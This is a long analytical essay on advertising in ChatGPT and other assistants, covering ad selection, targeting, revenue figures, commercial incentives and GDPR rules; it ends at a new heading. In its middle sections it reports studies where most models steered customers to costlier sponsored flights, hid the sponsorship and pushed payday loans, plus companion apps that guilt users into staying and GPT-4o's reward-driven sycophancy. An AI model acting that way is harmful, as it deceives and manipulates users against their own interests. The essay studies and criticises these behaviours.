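The day after the test began, Battelle (2026) wrote in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* that OpenAI was starting as Google and Facebook had, with a small, harmless-looking link. He expected OpenAI to develop it into a sophisticated platform "over the next few years", and noted that the company had reserved the right to add new formats, objectives and ways of buying. OpenAI added all three within eight months. His prediction that the platform would "make Instagram look tame" has not yet come true.

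### From a question to an advertisement

Suppose Ana's knee has recovered. She asks ChatGPT which shoes would suit a first marathon, mentions that she runs on roads, and then says she wants to spend less than $120. OpenAI described what its software does with such a conversation in October 2026, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises the process:

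1. *Reading intent.* Software turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, lists of numbers that put texts with similar meanings close together.
2. *Choosing candidates.* The system searches for advertisements whose embeddings lie near those of the conversation. A language model trained for the job also interprets the chat and nominates candidates.
3. *Checking.* Each candidate has to pass checks on eligibility, relevance and engagement. Filters remove duplicates, advertisements that break OpenAI's rules and those whose budget has run out.
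4. *Running the auction.* A separate program, not the language model, picks the winner and sets the price.
5. *Placing.* A last check drops an advertisement that is inappropriate or arrives too late. Otherwise it appears below the answer with a label, and a different model writes a neutral introduction to it.

*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the model in the second step infers what a user wants from several messages. It can therefore combine the marathon, the roads and the $120, even though Ana's last message mentioned only the money. A search engine usually has only a few words to use.

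Advertisers in ChatGPT describe the conversations where their product would be relevant, instead of buying keywords. According to *LLM Ads Explained* (Gupta, 2026), they do this in a "context hint" of up to 280 characters. OpenAI warns in its guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, that a hint guides the matching but doesn't guarantee that an ad will appear in a particular conversation. OpenAI is therefore left to judge almost entirely on its own what the user wants.

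The guide recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click. At $4 a click, an advertiser would match February's price of $60 per thousand views if 15 of every thousand viewers clicked. The auction is second-price and weighted by relevance, broadly like Google's. In February OpenAI said it would put the ad most relevant to the chat first. It now says it considers relevance and bids together, so a high bidder can beat a more relevant competitor.

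The advertising software runs separately from the model that answers Ana, so a fault in one doesn't delay the other. ChatGPT has no access to the advertisement unless she shares it. This separation makes it difficult for an advertiser to alter an answer directly, but OpenAI's need for advertisers might still affect its models in other ways.

If Ana clicks the ad and buys the shoes, OpenAI's version of Meta's Pixel can report the purchase to OpenAI. The shop's server can also report it directly through a connection called the Conversions API. OpenAI gives the shop total figures and can use the reports to find other people who are likely to buy. OpenAI also learns from the reports what people did after they left ChatGPT. *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) describes better measurement as a way to show users more relevant advertisements.

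In most campaigns, advertisers now pay by the click or aim for outcomes such as purchases, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI gives the example of an online shop whose sales over 28 days were worth three times what it spent on advertisements. OpenAI sells the advertising, so it has a reason to pick a flattering example, and the figure doesn't show how many of those customers would have bought anyway.

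### Past chats and memory

OpenAI uses old conversations to choose advertisements if the user has ad personalisation switched on. Its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, lists past chats and memory among the information it may then use, along with which advertisements the user hid or clicked on. Press accounts in August 2026 disagreed about whether OpenAI used old conversations this way.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, wrote that what ChatGPT remembers from earlier chats "doesn't come into it, at least not yet". That is correct for someone who has not agreed to personalisation. Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, objected that reports of this kind were leaving out the other case. OpenAI's European privacy policy sets out three modes for people on the free plan and Go:

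- *Personalised advertising* draws on account details, the content of chats, past chats, device information and a record of which advertisements the person viewed. OpenAI relies on the user's consent.
- *Generic advertising* draws on the current chat, location, time of day and type of device. OpenAI relies on its "legitimate interest", a ground in European law that doesn't require consent.
- *Free use without advertising* comes with extra restrictions. On the help page these are fewer messages and no access to some tools, such as image generation.

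Americans can opt out of personalised advertising, but OpenAI has to ask Europeans to opt in. At first, OpenAI did not offer it in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, so Pogorelec's description fitted users there better than it fitted Americans.

Switching personalisation off doesn't remove the advertisements, which "may still be based on your current chat", according to the setting's description. OpenAI counts the whole thread as the current chat. The thread reveals little if the user starts a new chat for every question, but one kept going for months may contain a good deal of personal history.

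OpenAI also promises not to place advertisements near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, so none should have appeared near Ana's earlier question about her knee. It promises never to give advertisers such information. Neither promise prevents OpenAI from using the note about her operation to choose an advertisement in a later chat about shoes.

### OpenAI's principles and the tools it sells

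OpenAI says its advertising follows five principles: advertising helps pay for wider access to AI, ads don't influence answers, conversations stay private from advertisers, users have control, and the company doesn't optimise for time spent. In February, it also promised to prevent "narrow ads targeting".

OpenAI describes this differently to advertisers. On its sales page, it invites them to "go beyond keywords with richer context signals". The two descriptions are consistent because OpenAI can use a conversation to choose an advertisement without showing the conversation to anyone. Google and Facebook have long made the same distinction between selling access to users and selling their records.

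The promise of privacy still has limits. Suppose a bank writes a context hint for people who are thinking of changing banks. If a customer clicks on the advertisement and logs in, the bank can guess what the conversation was about without seeing it, though the guess is uncertain because hints only guide the matching. Advertisers see more with Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI introduced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks can talk to an agent that a business sponsors, and OpenAI says the advertiser sees the messages sent directly to that agent. People may well write to it as openly as they write to ChatGPT.

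OpenAI's help page says that it chooses advertisements using "information that stays within ChatGPT". This is at best incomplete, because advertisers send OpenAI reports of purchases and, since the summer, have also been able to upload lists of people.

### 404 Media's test of uploaded lists

The technology site 404 Media tested the system in October 2026 by buying two advertisements. Both carried the message "ChatGPT isn't private" and linked to the site's report on the contractors who read people's chats. The site used the context hint to ask to reach people discussing privacy or current AI topics, according to *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026).

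Cox also found that an advertiser, who could be "essentially a random person", can upload email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, which identify individual phones. OpenAI looks for matching ChatGPT users and can show the advertisement only to them. Cox acknowledged that this is fairly standard in the industry. Zach Edwards, who co-founded a company that collects data on online advertising, told 404 Media that OpenAI was "boiling the frog" and hoping users wouldn't notice.

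An OpenAI spokesperson replied that being on a list does not by itself trigger an ad, and that the company usually deletes uploaded files within 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, advertisers can target a list only if at least 25,000 of its entries match ChatGPT users. If half of the addresses matched, an advertiser would need a list of 50,000. Cox instead describes the minimum as a list of more than 25,000 entries.

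This threshold is a real safeguard because it prevents advertisers from targeting a single person by uploading one email address. Comparable tools from Google and Meta can work with a thousand people or fewer. An advertiser who includes one list and excludes another must still have 25,000 people left, which blocks an obvious way around OpenAI's threshold. But the instructions mention no such check when an advertiser narrows a list by location, so a national list might still be used to target a small group in one town.

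Lists of people to exclude no longer have a minimum size. PPC Land (2026) sensibly explains that a small exclusion list keeps advertisements away from a few people without concentrating them on anyone.

Cox asked whether OpenAI hashes raw addresses on upload, as Meta does, and got no clear answer. Hashing would not prevent the targeting, but without it OpenAI may hold readable addresses until it deletes the file, including those of people who have never used ChatGPT.

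Advertisers can also use a list to multiply their bids by between 0.1 and 10. A shop that normally bids $4 a click could bid $40 for its best customers. If the auction multiplied each bid by a relevance score, the shop's advertisement, with a score of 0.2, would get 8 points, while a competitor bidding $4 with a score of 0.8 would get 3.2. OpenAI's actual formula may give high bids less weight, but the tool lets an advertiser make up for low relevance by bidding more.

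Advertisers already use customer lists on other platforms. A phone company, for example, can show its customers an advertisement on Instagram. In ChatGPT, it can try to reach them during a relevant conversation, such as when they are asking how to leave the company.

### Meta, Google and the other assistants

Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see on its apps, and began doing so on 16 December. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may later see advertisements for hiking boots. Meta excludes sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics, and initially left out the European Union, the UK and South Korea. Elsewhere, users who talk to Meta AI cannot opt out.

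Meta can therefore make money from a conversation without putting an advertisement in it. OpenAI labels advertisements and separates them from answers, but those measures would not help a Meta user, who may see an advertisement for the boots on Instagram days later and not connect it with the chat. On this point, ChatGPT's users have more control than Meta's.

Google has mostly extended its search advertising to AI. It began showing ads in AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and had added eleven more countries by December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). Advertisers don't need to buy these ads separately. Ads from their existing Google search and shopping campaigns can appear above, below or within an overview, according to the survey of official policies in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial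 Intervention* (2026).

| Company | Advertisements | Use of conversations to choose them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Below ChatGPT's answers and during image generation | Current chat, plus past chats and memory with personalisation on |
| Meta | On Facebook, Instagram and its other apps | Chats with Meta AI, with no opt-out |
| Google | In and around AI Overviews and in AI Mode, its conversational search | The search itself, with the signals its search advertising already uses |
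| Microsoft | In Copilot, apart from the answers | The current conversation |
| Amazon | In its shopping assistant, from tests of Rufus in 2024 | The shopper's question |
| xAI | Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they could pay to appear in Grok's suggestions | Matching products to the user's problem, in Musk's description |
| Perplexity | None, after an earlier trial | None |
| Anthropic | None in Claude | None |

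Google was more cautious about Gemini, its chatbot. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the company had no plans to put advertisements in it. Google could wait because its search engine was already showing advertisements beside AI answers.

Perplexity started selling sponsored follow-up questions in late 2024 but later gave up advertising because its executives feared that users would doubt the answers. Anthropic has promised not to show sponsored links beside conversations with Claude, let advertisers influence Claude's answers, or include product placements that users didn't ask for. This promise costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic gets most of its income from businesses and has far fewer free users. These examples show that an AI company can operate without advertising, but they don't show that it could also serve a billion people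 for free.

### What a weekly user is worth

On 31 August 2026, OpenAI said that advertising in ChatGPT had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue, the amount it would bring in over a year if sales stayed at their current level. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users, so this came to slightly less than $1 a year per user.

Meta earned $196.2 billion from advertising in 2025, and about 3.6 billion people used at least one of its apps each day at the end of that year. That is roughly $55 per daily user. Revenue per weekly user would be somewhat lower, though Meta doesn't publish a weekly count, but the company still earns around fifty times as much per person as OpenAI.

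Part of the gap is temporary. Many of ChatGPT's users lived in countries where advertisements had only just arrived, and subscribers to the more expensive plans never see any, so the users who do see them bring in more than the average. At February's price of $60 per thousand views, a dollar per user a year would mean about 17 views. Facebook's advertising revenue was about $3.70 per monthly user in 2011, seven years after it started, so a dollar after seven months of advertising is a reasonable start.

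In mid-2025 the average user sent about 1,300 messages a year, so a dollar of annual advertising revenue per user comes to less than a tenth of a cent per message. OpenAI does not publish its inference cost per message, so outsiders can't tell how much of the free service's cost this covers.

OpenAI's targets are much higher, at $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030, according to ypyl (2026), which reposts a story from the business magazine *Inc.* The 2026 target looked very difficult by the end of August. Even if OpenAI had earned $1 billion a year since its first day of advertising, it would have taken in only about $550 million by then, and would have needed almost six times that rate for the rest of the year. The 2030 target would require about $50 from each of two billion weekly users, which is close to what Meta earns per user now. OpenAI could get there by showing more advertisements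 or charging more for each one, and either would give it a stronger reason to use what it knows about people.

OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) gives a figure of 1.2 billion ChatGPT users a week by October, but some of ChatGPT's advertising space has gone unsold. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that OpenAI has turned to two outside advertising companies to find buyers for it. Advertisers bid through those companies' software, while OpenAI's own system still controls the advertisements. If OpenAI ever sent outside bidders a description of each user, it would recreate the leak of personal data that real-time bidding caused on the web.

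### Advertising's share of AI revenue

In his October 2026 post *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. ChatGPT's advertising revenue, at its August rate, equalled about 1 percent of that. Almost all the rest came from subscriptions and from businesses that pay to use the models.

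OpenAI's advertising revenue, at an annual rate of $1 billion, was equal to only 5 percent of the company's total revenue in 2025, and that total has grown since. An American who subscribes to ChatGPT Plus for $20 a month brings in $240 a year, as much as the advertising revenue from at least 240 average users. For now, OpenAI gains far more by persuading a free user to subscribe than by showing that person a few more advertisements.

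But OpenAI's advertising sales are growing quickly. *Just Ask for a Table* cites a reported sales rate of about $100 million a year in late March, within six weeks of the launch. By the end of August, sales had grown roughly tenfold. Much of that growth came from opening to more advertisers and countries, which OpenAI can't keep doing at the same pace.

These sums leave out Google, which doesn't report separately what it earns from advertisements beside AI answers. Its search business took in $63.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If 1% of that came from advertisements in or around AI Overviews, it would be $634 million, about two and a half times what ChatGPT's advertisements would earn in a quarter at their August rate.

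## How the source of revenue bears on what an AI system does

An AI company can charge users a fixed monthly fee, charge them for each use, or offer its product for free and sell advertisements. The choice affects how much the company gains when people use the product for longer, and whether it gains when they buy one brand instead of another.

### Monthly profit from one user

Suppose Ana uses an assistant for *h* hours a month, and each hour costs the company *c* in inference. The company's monthly profit from her depends on how it charges:

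- With a subscription at a flat price *s*, it earns *s* − *c*·*h*.
- With advertisements that bring in *r* an hour, it earns (*r* − *c*)·*h*.
- With usage pricing at *p* an hour, it earns (*p* − *c*)·*h*.

The numbers below are invented. They assume *s* = $20, *c* = $0.10, *r* = $0.15 and *p* = $0.25.

| Source of revenue | Profit at 30 hours | Profit at 60 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $17.00 | $14.00 |
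| Advertising | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| Usage pricing | $4.50 | $9.00 |

If Ana doubles her use, the subscription company loses $3 and the advertising company doubles its profit.

The advertising company can also earn more by learning about her, because *r* rises when it can predict what she will click on or buy. If better records raised *r* from $0.15 to $0.20, Ana's 30 hours would bring in $3.00, as much as doubling her use at the old rate. How much *r* rises with better records is less certain. On the web, Laub and colleagues found that recognising a person again was worth much more than knowing her browsing history.

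This assumes that *r* is higher than *c*. If advertisements brought in only $0.05 an hour, the company would lose $1.50 on Ana's 30 hours and $3.00 on 60, and it would want shorter conversations until it could sell better advertisements. Outsiders can't tell whether *r* is higher than *c* for ChatGPT's free users.

Usage pricing gives a company a reason to want long answers, much as Minitel's providers wanted long calls. But the customer sees the bill, so a business that pays for every page of output will notice a wordy model and can switch to a more concise one. Someone who pays nothing has less reason to track the length of the answers.

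### Renewals, upgrades and trust

On these figures, the subscription company earns the most each month if Ana pays but doesn't use the assistant, much as a gym does with members who stay home. But people who never go to the gym eventually cancel. Suppose subscribers who use the assistant for 30 hours a month have a 90 percent chance of renewing each month, and those who use it for 60 hours have a 95 percent chance. They stay for 10 and 20 months on average, so the company earns $170 from each lighter user and $280 from each heavier one. The heavier users' renewal rate would only have to be about 92 percent for the company to earn as much from them as from lighter users.

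A subscription company can therefore want engagement too. The calculation assumes that the extra hours cause people to renew, which may be wrong. People who find a product useful tend to use it more and to keep paying for it, so a company that merely kept them talking might increase its costs without gaining renewals.

More use can also raise revenue through upgrades. If doubling a free user's hours raised her monthly chance of subscribing by one percentage point, the company could expect another $1.70 a month (1 percent of $170), slightly more than the extra $1.50 from advertising. Chats can also help train the next model, whoever pays for the current one, though an hour in which the model fails in a new way is more useful for training than an hour of small talk.

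Concern for its reputation, however, gives a company a reason not to trick users into spending more hours on its product. If 5 percent of the advertising company's users leave each month, the average user stays for 20 months and brings in $30. A trick that doubled users' hours would increase that revenue unless it also doubled the rate at which they left. A subscriber is worth much more, so a subscription company loses more for each person it drives away.

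Even after these adjustments, a company paid by advertisers might gain when Ana buys the $110 shoes instead of the $60 pair, while a company that lives on subscriptions gains nothing unless it also takes a commission on sales. Brin and Page warned about this incentive in 1998, and the incentive does not depend on how long people use the product.

### Instructions, rewards and metrics

An incentive does nothing to an AI system until somebody acts on it. There are three main ways in which a company's need for revenue could reach a model's behaviour:

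- *Instructions.* Whoever runs a chatbot can add a system prompt, a text that the model reads before the user's messages. A travel site could add a sentence about favoured airlines in the morning and delete it in the evening. Its staff can read that sentence, but its customers usually can't.
- *Training rewards.* In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the score counted clicks on advertisements or the length of chats, the model could learn to increase them by methods that nobody had thought of or described.
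- *Product metrics.* Before a release, a company can give a new version to a small share of its users and compare the results with those of the old one, which is called an A/B test. If managers always keep the version that people return to most, they may end up selecting for flattery even though no instruction asked for it.

Instructions are easier to study than training rewards or test results, because a researcher can write an instruction and see how the system responds. Normally only the company can see those rewards and results, and the best public account of them comes from a mistake.

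### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what pleased them instead of what was true or useful. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the old version the next day.

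OpenAI explained that it had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including ones to memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, even though each change had looked beneficial by itself.

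The A/B tests then produced a misleading result. They measured ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and "usage patterns", and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and it trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts.

Much about the cause is still unknown. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and did not say how much each change contributed. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on its community forum, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It did not mention revenue in either account. Outsiders cannot repeat the training with one reward removed to test that reward's effect.

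ChatGPT carried no advertisements when it became sycophantic, so advertising revenue cannot have been the immediate cause. A company that sells subscriptions also wants people to like its product, and thumbs-up ratings are an easy way to measure that. The episode is therefore evidence that charging users is not enough to keep a model honest. It is weaker evidence that commercial pressure caused the sycophancy, because a non-profit laboratory that trained on the same ratings could have made the same mistake.

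### Sponsored flights and payday loans

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how a company's instructions affect what models recommend. The researchers set up 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site, with a system prompt that encouraged but did not require them to favour certain sponsoring airlines. When a customer asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, and picked the sponsors at random so that a model's bias for or against a particular airline would not affect the result.

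Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. The models recommended it 64 percent of the time to customers whose messages suggested they were well off, and 49 percent of the time to those whose messages suggested they were poorer.

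In another test, the customer had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored flight. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, but when models mentioned the sponsored one, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65 percent of cases on average. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never disclosed it, though in reasoning mode it never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer wanted.

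The harshest test involved a customer in serious financial trouble. The system prompt instructed models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term, very expensive loans, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus promoted them in at most 1 percent of its replies, while every other model in this test did so in at least 60 percent. The difference shows that a developer can train a model to refuse a harmful promotion, and that most had not.

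*Just Ask for a Table* partially repeated the study with ten newer open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models chose the sponsored flight in 46.9 percent of trials. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers also varied the site's commission and the customer's wealth. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 percent changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. The model was following a request to favour sponsors, and the amount the site would earn had very little effect on its recommendations.

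The same researchers tried adding a sentence to the customer's message. When the customer asked for a neutral comparison table and then for the cheapest acceptable flight, sponsored recommendations fell to 1 percent in the open-weight models and to zero in OpenAI's two. The paper's title credits the table, but the request also told the model to choose by price, which nearly determines the recommendation. Telling the models to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors cut the rate to 3.7 percent, which is better evidence that customers can protect themselves. However, few customers would know to write that, because they cannot see the instruction.

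These rates depend partly on which AI model the researchers used to classify the replies. The same replies produced a sponsored rate of 47, 65 or 71 percent with different classifiers. The figures for undisclosed sponsorship are even less reliable, since one classifier found it in 5 percent of replies and another in 34 percent. The payday loan test avoided this problem by searching for the lenders' names and a few phrases. By that measure, open-weight models promoted payday loans in 958 of 1,000 trials. But a keyword search also counts replies that warn against the loans. The researchers checked 30 replies and estimated that this inflated the result by less than 2 percent, though 30 replies are too few to establish so low a figure.

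None of these experiments measured ChatGPT's advertising, which OpenAI runs separately from the model that writes the answers. They are more relevant to travel sites, shops and banks that build their own assistants on these models, because any of them could write such an instruction today. Users would not necessarily be able to detect the instruction from the quality of the answers. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that asking models to work advertisements into their answers lowered their scores on some standard tests by only about 2 percent.

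Wu and colleagues point out that they tested prompts, not training rewards. A preference learned in training might be harder for customers to escape, because there would be no instruction they could tell the model to ignore.

### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Besides selling a favoured product, a company can also try to profit from a conversation by making it longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times for each app. In reply to the goodbyes, some companions said that the user was leaving too soon, others that they needed the user, and a few described grabbing the user's arm.

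| App | Carried advertisements, by the researchers' account | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | 31% |
| Character.ai | No | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4 percent. The paper's abstract gives 43 percent, which does not match these counts.

De Freitas and colleagues note that advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases all benefit from longer use. The table fits that view better than the idea that advertising alone explains the tactics. The two apps with the highest rates of these tactics carried advertisements, but so did Chai, which had the lowest rate among the five apps that used them. Flourish, the only app that did not use them, is a wellness app run by a company with a legal duty to pursue a public benefit, and it sold no premium extras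 at the time of the study. Six apps are too few to separate the effect of revenue from that of their other differences.

The audit also can't show that anyone at these companies planned the replies. Users write many of Character.ai's characters, and a model imitating a clingy lover may beg even if no one told it to raise engagement. Managers who tracked session length would still have little reason to stop the begging.

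To find out whether such replies keep people talking, the researchers asked 1,161 people to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a polite farewell, people stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the companion said it had one more thing to say before they left, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.60 messages. Appeals to guilt kept them for about 42 seconds. Curiosity and anger explained part of the extra time, but enjoyment did not. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, people said again that they wanted to leave. In a later experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

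These relative effects are large, but the sums are small. On the invented figures above, an extra 82 seconds earns an advertising company about a tenth of a cent. If Ana said goodbye 30 times a month, the tactic would bring in roughly 3 cents. That gain would disappear if the share of users who leave each month rose from 5 to about 5.1 percent. The tactic therefore makes commercial sense only if it drives away almost no users, or if it builds a habit that lasts beyond the goodbye.

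The last experiment in the paper suggests that some tactics carry little risk of driving users away. The researchers showed 1,137 people one of these replies and asked, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after an appeal to guilt and 74 after the grabbed arm. After the promise of one more thing it was 43, about the same as after the neutral farewell. People's stated intentions about an imaginary app are weak evidence of what they would do, but the result is a problem for anyone who expects reputation to restrain companies, because the tactic that held people longest was also one they did not resent. In Harvard University's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas advised apps that profit from engagement to consider giving up these tactics, or at least using only some of them.

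### Political persuasion

A chatbot could also try to change people's minds. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. In the flight tests, however, Grok 4.1 Fast was far more likely than Claude 4.5 Opus to recommend the sponsor, so a model's persuasiveness is a poor predictor of whether it will use that skill for a sponsor.

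An everyday assistant that secretly pushed a political view would probably have few opportunities to do so. Someone who asks for a recipe gives it no chance to discuss economic policy, and an argument that has to stay hidden cannot be very forceful.

Shopping gives an AI assistant many more chances to influence people than politics does. Ana may have a firm view on taxes but no preference between two brands of running shoe. When she asks which to buy, the assistant can influence her choice just by naming one, without waiting for an opportunity or changing her mind.

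### The "intention economy"

Chaudhary and Penn described a broader form of this danger in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in December 2024, more than a year before ChatGPT carried advertisements. They argued that language models could create a market for data that signals what people intend to do. They called this market the "intention economy" and presented it as a successor to the attention economy, in which companies compete for people's time.

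Chaudhary and a co-author start from the difference between momentary attention and a plan. The University of Cambridge, where both worked, summarises the intention economy as the attention economy "plotted in time", meaning that companies would connect how people pay attention and express themselves with the choices they later make. Chaudhary expected advertisers to find it extremely profitable to target lasting intentions. A model could adapt to a person's vocabulary, politics and even taste for flattery. *AI-driven ‘intention economy’ might manipulate user decisions* quotes Chaudhary's warning that companies would learn to "sell our desires before we have even fully comprehended what they are".

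Some of the evidence for the thesis was thin. The same article reports that Chaudhary and Penn cited a 2023 request by OpenAI for data that "expresses human intention". OpenAI wanted material to train models on, and gave long pieces of writing and conversations as examples. Asking for such material is very different from planning to sell forecasts of what people want.

Their prediction that companies would detect and sell intentions has nevertheless held up well. OpenAI's advertising software infers from several messages that Ana wants road shoes for less than $120, and advertisers pay to reach her at that moment. The idea is older than its name, because Google has sold advertisements beside searches that state an intention, such as a search for running shoes, since 2000. A chat can reveal the intention earlier, when Ana mentions a marathon but has not yet thought about shoes. It is not yet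 clear whether this is extremely profitable, since ChatGPT's advertising was earning only about $1 a year per weekly user in August 2026.

The evidence that companies can create or redirect intentions is much weaker. The companion apps changed what people did for a minute or so, but most of those who stayed still wanted to leave. Argyle et al. (2025) tested whether AI political messages are more persuasive when tailored to the individual. All four kinds of persuasion they tried changed attitudes, but neither tailoring nor conversation did much better than one generic message. If the same holds for products, a company gains more from knowing when someone wants shoes than from knowing how to tailor an ad to her.

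That leaves a narrower version of the thesis. A person who has formed an intention but not chosen a product is easy to influence, and the flight experiments show that most models will promote a sponsor's product at that moment if the operator asks. The experiments did not measure how many customers would follow the advice. They also needed no personal data beyond a few hints about the customer's income, so the danger does not depend on the detailed profiles that Chaudhary and Penn had in mind.

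### The companies' reply

OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it does not optimise for time spent. Keeping the advertising system separate from the one that produces answers is a good defence against the kind of instruction that Wu and colleagues tested, but it does not by itself determine which rewards the company uses in training. A company could also keep the promise about time spent and still prefer the version of a model that brings people back most often.

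Companies also have a commercial reason for restraint. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a platform's survival often depends on whether people find it helpful, so a company has to weigh quick profits from advertisements against the users it may lose. This reason is strongest when users can recognise the behaviour. A user may learn from a friend that they paid twice as much for a flight, but will probably never find out that they got slightly worse advice about shoes.

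After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases, treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a launch, and give more weight to its testers' judgement. These changes address the errors it had described and show that a company can overrule its own metrics when the fault is obvious.

OpenAI's most general commitments are in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026, says the guidance now rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), says that honesty includes being truthful about what the model does, and that human agency means strengthening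 people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. A model that followed both values would tell a customer that an airline had paid for the model's recommendation.

The Spec also sets out a chain of command. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both sets of limits. For example, a travel site that builds an assistant is a developer, so its request to favour three airlines takes priority over a customer's preference for impartial advice, as long as the request stays within OpenAI's boundaries. How far developers can put their own interests ahead of users' preferences therefore depends on where OpenAI sets those boundaries in cases that are neither fraudulent nor harmless.

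Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar in philosophy and practice to the old one, which he thinks was solid. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach the model little about difficult cases. A sponsored flight is a difficult case when the customer can easily afford it and the airline is good. Even a clear rule may not be enough, since the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released its sycophantic April 2025 update.

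## What limits the use of personal data by AI companies

OpenAI wrote its Model Spec and can change it, but it has much less control over the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018.

### Consent and legitimate interest

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data. The law lists six, and AI companies mostly argue about two of them:

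- *Consent* means that a person has freely agreed to a specific use and can withdraw as easily as she agreed.
- *Legitimate interest* needs no agreement. The company must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it and show that the effect on people does not outweigh the aim. People can then object.

A company that needs Ana's consent can't use her data until she agrees, whereas one that can rely on legitimate interest can start at once, and she has to find the form if she wants to object.

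Meta avoided asking for consent to personalised advertising for more than five years. It first argued that its contract with users required it to personalise advertisements. The Irish regulator, which supervises Meta in Europe, fined it €390 million in January 2023 for relying on that argument. Meta switched to claiming a legitimate interest in April, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in July that this was not sufficient either. Meta began asking for consent in November. The law worked in the end, but Meta kept earning money from the practice while regulators and courts considered its arguments.

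AI companies have had more success relying on legitimate interest for training. In 2024 Meta agreed to the Irish regulator's request to postpone training on Europeans' public posts. It went ahead on 27 May 2025, leaving out private messages and giving users a form to object. A German consumer group had asked a court in Cologne to stop the training. The court refused, partly because it saw no less intrusive way for Meta to achieve its aim, and partly because users could object or make their posts private. It was ruling on an urgent application, so a full trial could still end differently.

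X did worse because it began training Grok on Europeans' posts before giving them a proper chance to refuse. The Irish regulator took it to court in August 2024. The case ended a month later, when X agreed never to use the posts it had gathered for this purpose between May and August. X could still train on later posts if it followed the rules.

Objecting to the use of personal data for AI training has little effect once training is over, and it does little to help people without an account who appear in other people's posts. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that companies can develop AI on the basis of legitimate interest.

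### "Pay or consent"

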